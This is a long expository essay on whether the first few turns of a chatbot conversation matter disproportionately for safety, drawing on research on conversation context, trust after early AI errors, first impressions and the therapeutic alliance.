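# How Much the Opening Turns of an AI Conversation Matter for Safety

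## What opening turns are and what "weight" can mean

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text until they can produce fitting text of their own. People ask them for help with homework and computer code, but also with chest pains, custody disputes, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. A reply can be unsafe because it helps someone hurt other people, for instance by giving instructions for a weapon, or because it hurts its reader, for instance by getting a drug dose wrong or agreeing with a delusion.

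Some people claim that the first few exchanges of an AI conversation affect safety more than their number suggests. If so, a good first reply makes the conversation much safer, and a developer will struggle to recover from a bad one. But the claim may only mean that most conversations are short, or that conversations that start badly tend to continue badly. Neither would show that a better start leads to a better ending.

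### Turns and context

A turn is one user message and the reply to it. Opening turns are the first one to three turns of a conversation. The cutoff at three is a convenience, since the technology works the same way on the fourth turn as on the third.

Each time the user sends a message, the software around a chat model puts together a transcript of the conversation and feeds it to the model from the beginning. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, describes this input as a list of messages, each labeled as coming from OpenAI, an outside developer, the user, the model itself or a tool such as a program the model can run. The context is all the text a model reads before it writes its next reply, including its own earlier replies. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page for developers, the input to each turn holds the whole previous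 history plus the new message, and the output "becomes part of the input for the next turn".

In a conversation of n turns, reply k is part of the input to the n − k replies after it. With ten turns, the first reply feeds into nine others, the fifth into five and the ninth into one. Early replies therefore have more chances to affect later ones, but a sentence can be in the input to nine replies without changing any of them.

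Very long conversations can lose their beginning. Some of Anthropic's models accept up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), which is several books' worth, so most chats never come near the limit. When a ChatGPT conversation outgrows what the model can process, OpenAI cuts the history, favouring the newest and most relevant information, and the user may not know which parts are gone. Anthropic explains that chat apps can also drop the oldest text first, and that developers can have the server replace earlier parts with a summary. The first reply may then be missing from the model's input while the user still remembers it.

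### What comes before the first message

A conversation often begins before the user's first message. The Claude apps start every conversation with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the company. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, this text provides current information and encourages certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually, and the company revises it from time to time. Two studies of the same chatbot a few months apart may therefore have tested different openings without the researchers knowing.

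Stored memory also complicates what counts as an opening turn. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources for a reply in a new conversation. Users can start a temporary chat without this personalization, though OpenAI may still use limited safety-relevant context in rare, high-risk situations. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that, by default, Claude's memory is on for individual accounts and leaves out sensitive subjects such as health. A man who talked about his job and his depression last week may find that Claude remembers only his job.

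A "first turn" can be a new user's first message to an AI system, or the first message in a regular user's latest chat with a system that has notes on them. Any test of opening turns has to keep this earlier material constant, or at least record it.

### Three kinds of weight

*Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) sorts the uses of data into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction. Counterfactual prediction means working out what would have happened if the world had been different. The claim that opening turns matter for safety can be descriptive, predictive or counterfactual.

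Exposure weight is the share of all turns, or of all expected harm, that falls in opening turns. This descriptive measure starts with a count of real conversations, such as the 142,808 publicly shared ones that *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected from five chatbots. The two shares can differ. For example, if long conversations are rare but dangerous, opening turns could account for most turns but little of the harm.

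Predictive weight is how well the opening predicts the rest of the conversation, whatever the cause. Causal weight is how much the later turns change when only the opening changes.

A shop's support chat shows the difference. A customer opens with a furious message because the shop has charged her twice and ignored two emails, and the conversation ends badly. Across thousands of chats, the manager finds that angry first messages predict bad endings very well, so they have high predictive weight. Now suppose a filter rewrites every angry message as a polite one before the support agent sees it. The anger had some causal weight if the endings improve because agents had been reacting badly to the tone, but none if they stay just as bad because the customers still haven't been refunded. If most customers leave after two messages, openings also have high exposure weight, regardless of how anyone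 behaves in them.

Prediction and causal analysis also differ mathematically. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) defines prediction as finding the function f that minimizes the expected error E[ℓ(Y, f(X))]. Here X could be everything known after the opening, Y the later outcome, and ℓ the penalty for a wrong forecast. A causal analysis can instead aim to measure E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where Y(1) is the outcome with the changed opening and Y(0) is the same conversation's outcome without the change. No conversation happens both ways, so researchers have to estimate this difference by comparing groups. The paper concludes that "High predictive accuracy does not identify a causal effect". A real average effect may also be of little use for forecasting any particular conversation.

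Each kind of weight supports a different decision. Exposure weight helps a company decide where to focus its testing, and high predictive weight means it could build an early alarm. Only causal weight is a reason to expect that rewriting the first reply will make the rest of the conversation safer. Hernán and colleagues give a medical example of the difference between prediction and causation. A previous hospital stay may predict death among heart patients, but that doesn't mean keeping patients out of hospital would save lives.

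Conversation logs make it easy to mistake correlation for causation. *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) examines this problem on a crisis line where volunteers counsel people by text message. If counsellors who use more positive language get better results, the language may be helping, or they may have more congenial clients, who both draw out positive language and are easier to satisfy. Counsellors on the day shift may meet more such clients than those on the night shift. Counsellors and clients also react to each other. For example, counsellors write "you're welcome" after a client thanks them, but that doesn't mean they should write it more often.

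Looking only at the start of a conversation reduces the problem, since the two parties have had less time to influence each other, but it does not remove it, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Even a chatbot's first reply is a reaction to the user's first message. A cautious first reply will often follow a worrying request, and people who make worrying requests are more likely to end up in trouble whatever the system does. So if a company's logs showed that cautious openings come before bad endings, that alone would not be a reason to make the system less cautious.

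### The argument in five premises

The argument that opening turns have a large causal weight involves two paths, one through the user's mind and one through the transcript. It depends on five premises.

1. *The system's early behaviour shapes the user's trust.* To test this, researchers can give people different first replies at random and then measure trust, both by questionnaire and by whether they act on the advice. If trust comes out the same in every group, or depends only on what people thought of AI beforehand, the premise fails.

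2. *Trust shapes what the user discloses and what the user relies on the system for.* A correlation is weak evidence here, because telling a secret and getting a kind answer can itself build trust. It would be more convincing to change trust by some other route, say by telling half the participants in advance that the system has a good record, and to see whether disclosure and reliance move with it. The premise fails if people disclose according to how badly they need help, however much or little they trust the machine.

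3. *The system's early replies shape its later replies.* Researchers can test this without any human participants. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) holds the question fixed, varies the state the model was in just before it, and checks whether the answer shifts. Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, do something similar with personal conversations. They match how intimate the current message is and vary only what the user has revealed before it, because in natural conversations depth, duration, topic and order tend to change together. Evidence against the premise would come from a comparison like the one in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), which sets replies written with the full history beside replies written from a reduced one, for example without the model's own earlier answers. If the replies are equally good without them, those answers matter less than the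 premise requires. Equal quality would not quite settle the matter for safety, though, since two replies can be equally useful on average and still differ in how readily they go along with a dangerous plan.

4. *These effects last.* A difference at turn two is of little interest if it has gone by turn five. Kwok and colleagues measure persistence with a retention ratio, which divides the difference that remains at a later turn by the difference at the start of the measurement. A ratio near one means that the effect has held, and a ratio near zero means that it has washed out. The user's side needs its own measurements, if possible after a change of subject and again in a later session, because a person may carry an impression into a new chat that starts with an empty transcript.

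5. *Later repair is harder than a good start.* The comparison here is between conversations that begin well and conversations that begin badly and then get a proper correction, such as an apology with a better answer. If the repaired conversations catch up quickly, the premise is false and a bad opening is a cheap mistake. It gains support if they stay behind, or need many more turns to reach the same point.

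Even if opening turns influence the rest of a conversation, that influence could make it safer or more dangerous. A first reply that wins more trust is therefore not necessarily safer. A user who trusts the system may tell it about a plan for suicide, which gives it a chance to direct him to help. The same user may also take the wrong dose of a medication because the system recommended it.

The other gap is that most of the argument applies to any turn. The sixth reply can also win or lose trust, and it stays in the context too. Premises 1 to 4 could all be true even if the opening mattered no more than any other part of the conversation. To show that it matters more, someone has to also change a later turn and compare the effects.

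### The ideal experiment

Such an experiment would recruit people with real questions and give them all the same model with the same system prompt and no stored memory. Before anyone types a word, a random draw would put each person in one of four groups:

- A: the system runs as it normally does.
- B: the researchers alter the first reply, for example by putting a curt refusal where a useful answer would have been, and leave everything after it alone.
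- C: they make the same kind of alteration to the sixth reply only.
- D: they alter the first reply as in B and add a careful repair at the sixth.

Everyone then continues the conversation freely, and the researchers measure the same outcome for all of them, such as the rate of unsafe replies or whether people followed bad advice. The difference between B and A measures the causal weight of the first reply. The claim being tested holds only if that difference is larger than the one between C and A. Repair works if D has the same outcome as A.

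Random assignment matters most because, as Hernán and colleagues explain, it lets researchers estimate an average effect without bias even when they know little about the causes at work. It does this by ensuring that the participants' personalities, moods and needs differ between the groups only by chance.

Some difficulties would remain. In a ten-turn conversation, a change to the first reply has nine more turns to grow or fade, while a change to the sixth has only four, so researchers would need to measure the outcome both at the end and at the same number of turns after each change. People who get a curt refusal may also leave, so if the analysis covers only conversations that reached turn ten, group B will consist of unusually patient people. Counting everyone who started fixes that, but then the change at turn six will look weak partly because few people got that far, which mixes exposure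 weight into the causal estimate. Paying participants to finish sessions of a fixed length would avoid this but make the conversations less realistic.

Running the experiment may also be unethical. Zhang and colleagues note that randomized experiments are often infeasible in settings as sensitive as counselling, and an ethics board is very unlikely to approve giving a person in crisis a deliberately worse first reply. Researchers mostly have to work with parts of the design.

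Anthropic tells developers that its interface keeps no conversation between requests, so they must send the full history each time, and that the earlier assistant messages in it need not have come from Claude. An experimenter can therefore replace one of the model's replies and leave the rest of the history unchanged. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) use this method, which they call Turn Surgery, in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They take a finished conversation, replace a single reply with the word "Acknowledged", play back the user's recorded later messages and let the model write new replies to them. They then score the final answer and repeat the procedure for each earlier reply, so that the first position and the later ones get the same test. Because a model can give a different answer on a second run with nothing changed, they also replay some conversations unedited as a control.

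The user's messages in such a replay are recorded, so he cannot lose patience or decide to withhold something, and his third message may respond to an answer that no longer exists. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their effects leave out any way in which users would have adapted, which excludes every effect that works through trust. The neutral placeholder also tests what happens when a reply is missing, which is different from replacing a bad first reply with a good one, and the tasks are things like mathematics, code and database queries, where safety hardly comes up. A second language model playing the user can react to what it reads, as the personas of Kwok and colleagues do when they talk to the system under test, but nobody knows how closely its reactions track a real person's trust. Testing premises 1 and 2 requires experiments with live people.

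## First impressions between people and of machines

A first impression is the judgement someone forms of a person or thing in the first moments of contact, from very little information. Psychologists study these judgements by showing people "thin slices", very short samples of someone's behaviour. *Rapid Judgment in the Age of AI* (Mozgai, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1992 meta-analysis in which judgements based on a few seconds of behaviour predicted the outcomes of people's interactions better than chance.

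Someone who only watches a clip can't affect what happens later, so their first impression can have only predictive weight. A first impression has causal weight only if it changes what people do next. For example, a patient who finds a doctor cold may leave out an embarrassing symptom and get the wrong treatment. This can happen even if the doctor is kind, because inaccurate impressions also affect what people do.

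### Arguments on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteer editors discuss their changes on public talk pages, and some of these discussions end in insults. *Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the first comment and reply are enough to predict which discussions will end that way.

The researchers started from about 50 million conversations. They used a program that scores comments for toxicity to pick out candidates, which paid annotators then read. A conversation counted as having gone awry only if all three annotators saw a personal attack in the last comment. The earlier comments had to be civil, and the attacker had to be one of the two people who started the conversation. The researchers paired each of these conversations with the closest one in time from the same talk page that stayed civil. Without this matching, a program could do well just by detecting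 that the topic was politics or religion. This produced 635 pairs, or 1,270 conversations, averaging 4.6 comments each.

One pair of conversations comes from the talk page on the Dyatlov Pass incident, the deaths of nine hikers in the Urals in 1959. In one, an editor demands to know why the article leaves something out, and the reply is another pointed question. In the other, an editor wonders whether a newspaper is a reliable source, using phrases like "it seems" and "I don't think", and gets an answer. Most readers will have a guess about which one of the two ended in an insult.

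Across the whole collection, first comments in conversations that later went awry more often contained direct questions and sentences starting with "you". First comments in conversations that stayed civil more often contained greetings, thanks, hedges and offers to coordinate the work. In the first reply, "you" was again more common in conversations that went awry, while sentences starting with "I" or "we" were more common in those that stayed civil.

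The researchers then used a statistical model to predict, from the opening exchange alone, which conversation in each pair would end in an attack. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Information used | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Editors' experience and anonymity | 51.2% |
| Positive and negative words | 55.4% |
| All words, without their order | 56.7% |
| Politeness and type of opening | 61.6% |
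| Politeness, type of opening and toxicity score | 64.9% |
| Human volunteers (100 pairs, majority of three) | 72% |

Politeness and the type of opening help predict which conversations will end in an attack, but a model using them still picks the wrong conversation in 38 of 100 pairs, compared with 28 for human readers. Prediction is also harder in real life than in this test, where half of the conversations end in an attack. Suppose that only one conversation in a hundred does, and that a program classifies 65% of each kind correctly. Out of 10,000 conversations, it would flag 65 of the 100 that end in an attack and 3,465 of the 9,900 that don't, so fewer than one in fifty of its flags would be correct.

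Politeness and type of opening also predicted attacks that came later than the next remark, with 67.4% accuracy in the 282 pairs where the attack came after the fourth comment.

Zhang and colleagues say that their correlations don't show what causes a conversation to derail, and that randomized experiments could. One of their comparisons suggests that much of the trouble comes from the attacker's mood or character. When the future attacker wrote second, the opening comment looked much like the openings of civil conversations, and the warning signs became clearer only once the attacker joined in. But people who replied to a future attacker also used "you" unusually often, so they may have been pushing back and making things worse. Some conversations that looked likely to derail stayed civil because someone stayed calm or made amends.

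### The first 45 words of a police stop

Rho, Harrington and colleagues (2023) studied openings with much more at stake in *Escalated police stops of Black men are linguistically and psychologically distinct*. They analysed body-camera recordings of 577 stops of Black drivers by police in one medium-sized US city over a month. Of these, 81 escalated, meaning they ended in a search, handcuffing or an arrest. The researchers looked only at the officer's first 45 words to the driver, which took about 27 seconds. They had already removed nine stops in which those words gave the outcome away, for instance by mentioning a search.

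Officers gave no reason for the stop in 38% of the escalated cases and 15% of the others. They opened with an order in 22% of the escalated cases and 8% of the others. Orders and missing reasons were still associated with escalation after the researchers adjusted for the officer's race and gender, the driver's gender and local crime rates. A language model they trained on the 45 words told escalated stops from others with 71% accuracy, on a test set with equal numbers of each. That is close to the human volunteers' accuracy on Wikipedia.

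The press reported the prediction as a cause. According to PBS's *Study shows first words from police during traffic stops affect outcome*, the first 45 words "could determine how that encounter ended". Rho and colleagues are more careful, writing that an officer's choice of words does not make the outcome "preordained".

In the openings of the escalated stops, the researchers found no driver who refused an order or a question. This makes it hard to argue that officers were responding to hostile drivers. It also makes it less likely that officers' harsh first words led to searches by provoking drivers, at least in the first half minute.

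The officer may also have decided on a search beforehand. Officers recorded 94% of the stops as traffic violations, and the difference in language remained after the researchers adjusted for the legal reason given. But an officer can use a broken tail light as a pretext for stopping someone he already wants to investigate, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't know an officer's full motives. If he decided before leaving his car, a politer greeting would not have prevented the search. A police department could test whether the opening words affect the outcome by having randomly chosen officers always start with the reason for the stop.

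There is better evidence that the opening affects the person who hears it. In a second study, 188 Black men listened to clips of the officers' first 45 words, with the driver's voice masked, and imagined themselves in the driver's seat. They predicted a search, handcuffing or arrest 85% of the time when the officer gave an order and no reason, and 37% of the time when he gave a reason and no order. They also expected to feel worse and worried more about force in the stops that had actually escalated. The clips kept the officers' original speech, so some of the reaction may have been to tone of voice.

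### Early and late errors by machines

Cause and effect are easier to study with a machine than with a person, because researchers can decide what the machine does first. They can even show every participant the same answers and vary only the order. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) did this in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, using 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods. Each photograph had a species label that supposedly came from an AI system, and 19 of the labels were right and 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the right labels first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. Everyone rated their trust in the system after every five photographs.

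Among people with training in entomology, those who saw the errors first started with low trust, which rose only slightly when the labels became correct. Those who saw the correct labels first started with high trust, which fell as the errors appeared. One participant in the errors-first group noticed the improvement but wrote that the earlier mistakes had been "too scandalous".

The order did not significantly affect novices' trust. They trusted the system and overestimated its accuracy either way, probably because they couldn't tell wrong labels from right ones.

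Comparing trust right after an early error with trust right after a late one can be misleading. A user who judges a system only by its share of correct answers would rate it 0% after a wrong first answer, but 90% after nine correct answers and a wrong tenth. The early error leaves trust far lower at that moment, but after ten answers with one error, the rating is 90% whichever answer was wrong. First impressions have a special effect only if people who have seen the same answers in a different order still differ in how much they trust the system.

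At the end of the experiment, entomologists who had seen the correct labels first gave higher estimates of the system's accuracy than those who had seen the errors first. But in a trust questionnaire given at the same point, the effect of order narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The lasting effect on trust may therefore be smaller than it appears from the ratings during the task.

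Other experiments measured reliance, meaning whether people follow a system's advice. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, had 208 people judge 14 legal cases before and after seeing advice from an algorithm. Trust fell after both early and late errors but quickly recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered. *The Trust Recovery Journey* suggests that people build up trust while a system performs well, which makes them more tolerant of later errors.

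*When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports two experiments in which an early error caused a large and persistent drop in users' reliance on an algorithm, while a late error caused a smaller, temporary drop. Timing had no significant effect when users had more control over how to use the algorithm's predictions. That exception could matter for chatbots, since users can usually ask again, use only part of an answer or ignore it.

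Some evidence points the other way. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people each saw 14 images and were asked to imagine working as military operators or social media moderators. The classifier wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous, except in a control group that saw no errors. Average trust on a five-point scale was 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last.

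But the participants rated their trust only once, at the end. By then, those who saw the error first had seen 13 correct answers after it, while those who saw it last had seen none. The lower rating from those who saw it last could mean that recent errors affect trust more, or just that no correct answers followed to rebuild it. The gap is also small, at 0.1 points, and Freel and colleagues do not list the contrast between a severe first error and a severe last one among the significant ones. Some participants described a full recovery, from "bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool".

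A better start doesn't always seem to make people more tolerant of a later failure, and it may even make them lose more trust. In the robot experiment in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), people's trust fell more sharply when a failure followed a mild one, such as freezing for a moment, than when it followed a severe one. The paper's explanation is that the mild failure led people to expect a fairly stable robot.

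Overall, early errors seem to cause a larger immediate drop in reliance than later ones, while a severe error at the very end lowers a rating given right afterwards the most. The studies disagree about how long the damage from an early error lasts.

### Errors that users can't see

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used a task closer to a conversation than insect labels or legal predictions. In their first experiment, 123 students answered two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. The instructions described the model as "an advisor" and didn't mention that it was an AI.

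The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, and randomly assigned it to be right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The conversations averaged about six messages, roughly the length of a chat's opening turns. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

With this feedback, the model's record affected how often it persuaded students. In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against the student's own answer. It persuaded 95% of the students for whom it had been right in all four earlier conversations, and 61% of those for whom it had been wrong in all four. The second figure is high for an adviser with that record, though the students had felt unsure about the last question.

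The model was also persuasive before it had a track record. In the first conversation, it talked 61% of the students it tried to mislead out of a correct answer. The researchers had picked the questions because the students were especially confident about them.

Other participants got no feedback. Across the experiments, a consistently wrong model then persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for a consistently right one, so a series of bad answers had not made the model less persuasive. Jones and colleagues conclude that people's reliance on these advisers tended to start high and fell only when people had evidence of errors.

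The novices in the insect experiment behaved in much the same way. An error can lower a user's trust only if he notices it, and people often ask chatbots about things they don't know. Someone who gets a wrong answer about mixing two medicines may think the conversation is going very well. If so, the bad first reply harms him without lowering his trust, and he may come back with another question about his medicines.

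The participants were students answering puzzle questions, and the model had instructions to be as persuasive as possible. A person with a real medical problem might check more carefully, but might also be more frightened and less inclined to argue.

### Tone and certainty

Even a user who can't judge an answer can tell whether it sounds friendly or confident. *Rel-A.I* (2024) compares how people respond to identical expressions of certainty or doubt in different settings. Whether people relied on these expressions changed with the model's warmth, the subject, and their earlier interactions with the model. Under the heading "The Cost of Greetings", the paper warns about the trend towards friendlier models. So a phrase like "I'm fairly sure" can have a different effect after a cheerful greeting than after a dry one, even though the greeting is no evidence that the answer is right.

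The effect of warmth may be modest. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites earlier research in which warm and competent chatbots got more people to donate to charity. It also cites work in which warmth had a "subtle and indirect" influence on reliance, by nudging people to accept an AI's answer when they were very uncertain, which may be when they most need to check it.

In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on when people check a chatbot's answers, only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining their decisions. Four of them meant it as a criticism, including one who complained that the chatbot was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". The small number doesn't prove that warmth had no effect, because people don't always know what has influenced them. But the complaints suggest that cheerfulness can backfire once users notice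 mistakes.

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) describes an experiment in which each participant had 18 interactions with a chatbot. For one group, the chatbot switched to a new combination of warmth and competence after every two interactions, and participants rated it each time. This is a good way to measure how people respond to the current tone, but it can't show whether a warm first message still matters five turns later, because the tone kept changing.

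### First chats and repeated contact

People form part of their first impression of a machine before it has done anything. Mozgai and colleagues showed 354 people a 10-second video of a virtual human, an animated character that offers support to people caring for a relative. Among viewers who had never come across AI tools, 21% raised doubts about what the character could do or whether they could use it, compared with 10% of those who had used such tools. The experienced users were more likely to find the human-like figure unsettling (17% against 8.5%), although this difference fell just short of significance. Everyone saw the same video, so the character's behaviour can't explain the differences.

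What people learn from a first chat may also be limited to the system they talked to. *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 220 people in April 2023, when many still had little or no experience of chatbots. Some of them had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and the rest did not. Those who chatted became less afraid of the chatbot and enjoyed it more, and they also came to see its abilities more critically and realistically.

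Participants' feelings about AI in general hardly changed. They became less afraid of some familiar uses, such as medical AI, but not of more abstract or speculative ones, and their hopes for what AI could do for society stayed the same. Schmidt and colleagues compared a chat with no chat, so developers can't use the result to estimate how much harm a bad first chat does compared with a good one.

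A longer experiment casts doubt on the importance of the first meeting. In *Persuasion at First Sight?*, Ischen, Araujo and colleagues (2024) gave 242 people in the Netherlands recipe suggestions through a text-based virtual assistant over 15 weekdays. On days 5, 10 and 15, the assistant also recommended a little-known brand of lemonade, and participants filled in a questionnaire.

Trust in the assistant barely changed, with averages of 4.76, 4.74 and 4.81 on a seven-point scale. Attitudes towards the lemonade brand improved from 4.55 to 4.76 and then 4.91. People who trusted the assistant more than was usual for them on day 10 also liked the brand more than was usual for them on day 15, but there was no similar link between days 5 and 10. Ischen and colleagues conclude that persuasion needs some repeated interaction.

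This is weaker evidence against first impressions than it seems. The researchers first measured trust after a week of use, so people may have formed an opinion on the first day and kept it. The number of interactions had no effect on trust, but nearly everyone completed nearly all of them, which left little variation to study. There was also no comparison group without the repeated recommendations, so people may have warmed to the lemonade simply because they had seen its name several times.

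Trust can also grow within a single session. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), a study of people writing with the help of a language model, trust rose by an average of 0.11 points per turn on a seven-point scale. At that rate, ten turns would add about one point. Some participants' trust stayed flat, but for many the first few turns did not fix their level of trust.

### The first premise

The argument's first premise, that a system's early behaviour shapes the user's trust, is true when users can see whether the system is right, and tone can influence them even when they can't. But when a wrong answer looks as good as a right one, as it often will to someone asking for advice, the quality of the first reply may have little effect on trust. None of these experiments changed only a chatbot's first reply and compared the effect with that of the same change to the sixth, so they are no evidence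 that the first reply matters more.

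## Early therapeutic alliance and treatment outcome

The experiments on first impressions lasted between a few minutes and three weeks, whereas psychotherapy often lasts for months. For decades, researchers have asked patients early in treatment how they get on with their therapist, then checked who recovers. They measure the therapeutic alliance, which is the agreement between therapist and patient on goals and tasks, plus the bond between them. If a poor start to a long series of conversations does lasting damage, their data should contain some sign of it.

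### Goals, tasks and bond

Goals are what the patient wants from the treatment, such as being able to take a bus without panicking. Tasks are what the patient and therapist will do to reach those goals, such as practising with short rides. The bond is the trust, liking and respect between them. A patient can have one part without the others. For example, he may like his therapist and still think the exercises are a waste of time.

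*The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re et al., 2018) gives an example from the fifth session of a treatment for anxiety. The patient had agreed to keep a diary of his thoughts, but now calls it "damned silly stuff". The therapist asks what exactly is silly, without dropping the diary or insisting on it. The patient turns out to be afraid of what an honest look at himself might lead to, and unsure whether to discuss the diary with his wife. Flückiger and colleagues stress that a strong alliance often comes out of negotiation, and that agreement doesn't mean accepting whatever the patient proposes.

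Researchers usually measure the alliance by asking patients how much they agree with statements like "My therapist and I respect each other". The most common questionnaire, the Working Alliance Inventory, has a short form with four statements for each of the three parts of the alliance. The studies in the 2018 meta-analysis used 39 instruments, and even the best-known ones share less than half of their variance, so two studies of "the alliance" may measure somewhat different things.

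### How well the alliance predicts recovery

The meta-analysis combined 295 independent samples with about 30,000 patients in face-to-face therapy. The correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.278, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring this correlation shows that about 8% of the variation in outcome is associated with alliance. The link is modest but very consistent, as only 2% of the correlations were negative.

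That figure mixes ratings from all stages of treatment. Flückiger and colleagues also split them by when the patient, therapist or observer made the rating:

| When the alliance was rated | Correlation with outcome | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Early (sessions 1 to 5) | 0.22 | 5% |
| Middle | 0.21 | 4% |
| Late (last three sessions) | 0.30 | 9% |
| Average of several ratings | 0.29 | 8% |

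A correlation of 0.22 is too weak to predict any one patient's outcome well. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 57 of every 100 patients with an above-average early alliance will have an above-average outcome, compared with about 43 of every 100 with a below-average early alliance.

Late ratings of the alliance predict outcome best, probably because patients make them at nearly the same time as they report their final symptoms. Comparing early and middle ratings is more informative about openings. Early ratings predict outcome about as well as middle ones, even though patients make them further from the end of treatment. The alliance therefore has some predictive value early on, but no more than it has later.

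The correlation also depends on which outcome is measured. It was 0.17 for risk behaviours, significantly lower than for the most widely used depression questionnaire. This difference is relevant because safety concerns dangerous behaviour more than average mood. But nearly all the studies that measured risk behaviours involved people in treatment for drug or alcohol problems, and the alliance is generally a weaker predictor of outcomes in that group.

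*The first session is the one that counts* (2022) makes a much stronger claim for the opening. It followed 34 students at a Spanish university clinic through their first five sessions, and it calls the first session the most important contact because its statistical method gave that session the highest weight. The five weights were 0.203, 0.199, 0.201, 0.201 and 0.196, and each would have been 0.200 if every session had counted equally. The study also excluded anyone who attended fewer than five sessions, including any students who quit because the first went badly.

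A bad start may do most of its harm to those missing patients. *Dropout and therapeutic alliance* (2010), a meta-analysis of 11 studies with 1,301 participants, found that people with a weaker alliance were more likely to quit therapy. The difference was moderately large, at 0.55 standard deviations.

### Patients who already feel better

Suppose a woman with depression starts sleeping properly after her second session because her new tablets are working. She feels more hopeful, finds her therapist insightful and gives him a high rating in session three. Six months later she has recovered. Her early rating predicted this, but the alliance may not have contributed to her recovery.

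Flückiger and colleagues compared the correlation between alliance and outcome with and without adjustment for how ill patients were at the start and how much they had already improved. In 66 studies that reported both versions, adjustment reduced the correlation from 0.25 to 0.22, which was not a statistically significant drop. If the alliance were just a by-product of early improvement, the correlation should have shrunk much more. This is decent evidence against that explanation, although researchers can adjust only for what they have measured.

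A second approach is to look at whether the alliance or symptom improvement comes first. *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues, 2020) used ratings from each of sessions 1 to 7 in 17 studies, with 5,350 participants in nine countries. As in the earlier work, patients with a better average alliance in these sessions had fewer symptoms at the end of treatment. The correlation was 0.27, or 0.22 after adjusting for symptoms at the start.

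The researchers then compared each patient with himself. They wanted to know whether a session that he rated better than usual came before a week that was better than usual. In simplified form, their model is

S(t+1) = β₀ + β₁A(t) + β₂S(t) + error

where A(t) is the alliance rating after session t, S(t) is the symptom score at the start of that session, and S(t+1) is the score a week later. Each value is the distance from the patient's own average, divided by how much his scores usually vary. Including S(t) means that β₁ isn't simply picking up the fact that he already felt better before the session.

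The estimate of β₁ was −0.065. For a patient whose symptom score typically varies by four points, a session with an alliance one standard deviation better than usual was followed by a score about a quarter of a point lower. The effect was small but statistically reliable. It was somewhat stronger in patients whose alliance was good overall and weaker in those with more severe symptoms.

Symptoms also seemed to influence the alliance. When patients arrived with worse symptoms than usual, they rated the alliance lower at the end of that session, with a coefficient of −0.148. Flückiger and colleagues warn against comparing the sizes of the two effects, because symptoms and alliance were measured about 50 minutes apart in this direction and about a week apart in the other. They describe an upward spiral, in which improvements in alliance and symptoms each tend to precede further improvement in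 the other.

Measuring the alliance before symptoms still doesn't prove that the alliance caused the change in symptoms. A promotion at work, for example, could lift a patient's mood and improve both their alliance rating on Tuesday and their answers to a symptom questionnaire a week later. Randomly assigning patients to a good or bad alliance would settle the question, but the 2018 meta-analysis calls this unethical and conceptually impossible.

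Not every study finds that the alliance even predicts later changes in symptoms. In *The Temporal Associations of Therapeutic Alliance and Manual Adherence*, a study of 98 people with severe depression, the alliance score in week 5 was not associated with later changes in symptoms. *Whose alliance shapes whose appraisal?* (Rilveria, 2026) followed 54 pairs of clients and therapists in the Philippines for eight to ten sessions. Clients' alliance ratings mainly predicted how highly they rated the next session, with less support for a link to the severity of their illness.

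The analysis of sessions 1 to 7 also bears on the fourth premise, that early effects last. A better-than-usual alliance in one session hardly predicted a better-than-usual alliance in the next (coefficient 0.044, just short of statistical significance). At first sight, this suggests that an improvement in alliance fades within a week.

But the method could easily miss a lasting effect. If a very good first session raises all of a patient's later ratings, it also raises the patient's average, and the model uses only departures from that average. With about five sessions per patient, subtracting the average also biases estimates of carry-over downwards. We can learn little from the result about whether a good beginning lasts, though it suggests that ordinary fluctuations in a therapeutic relationship pass quickly.

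### Trusting people and growing trust

An early alliance rating combines a trait-like part and a state-like part. The trait-like part is the stable difference between patients, some of whom get on with most therapists, and the state-like part is the change within one patient over the course of treatment. Zilcha-Mano (2021), in *Toward Personalized Psychotherapy*, separates the two and attributes many of the conflicting findings in psychotherapy research to studies that mixed them.

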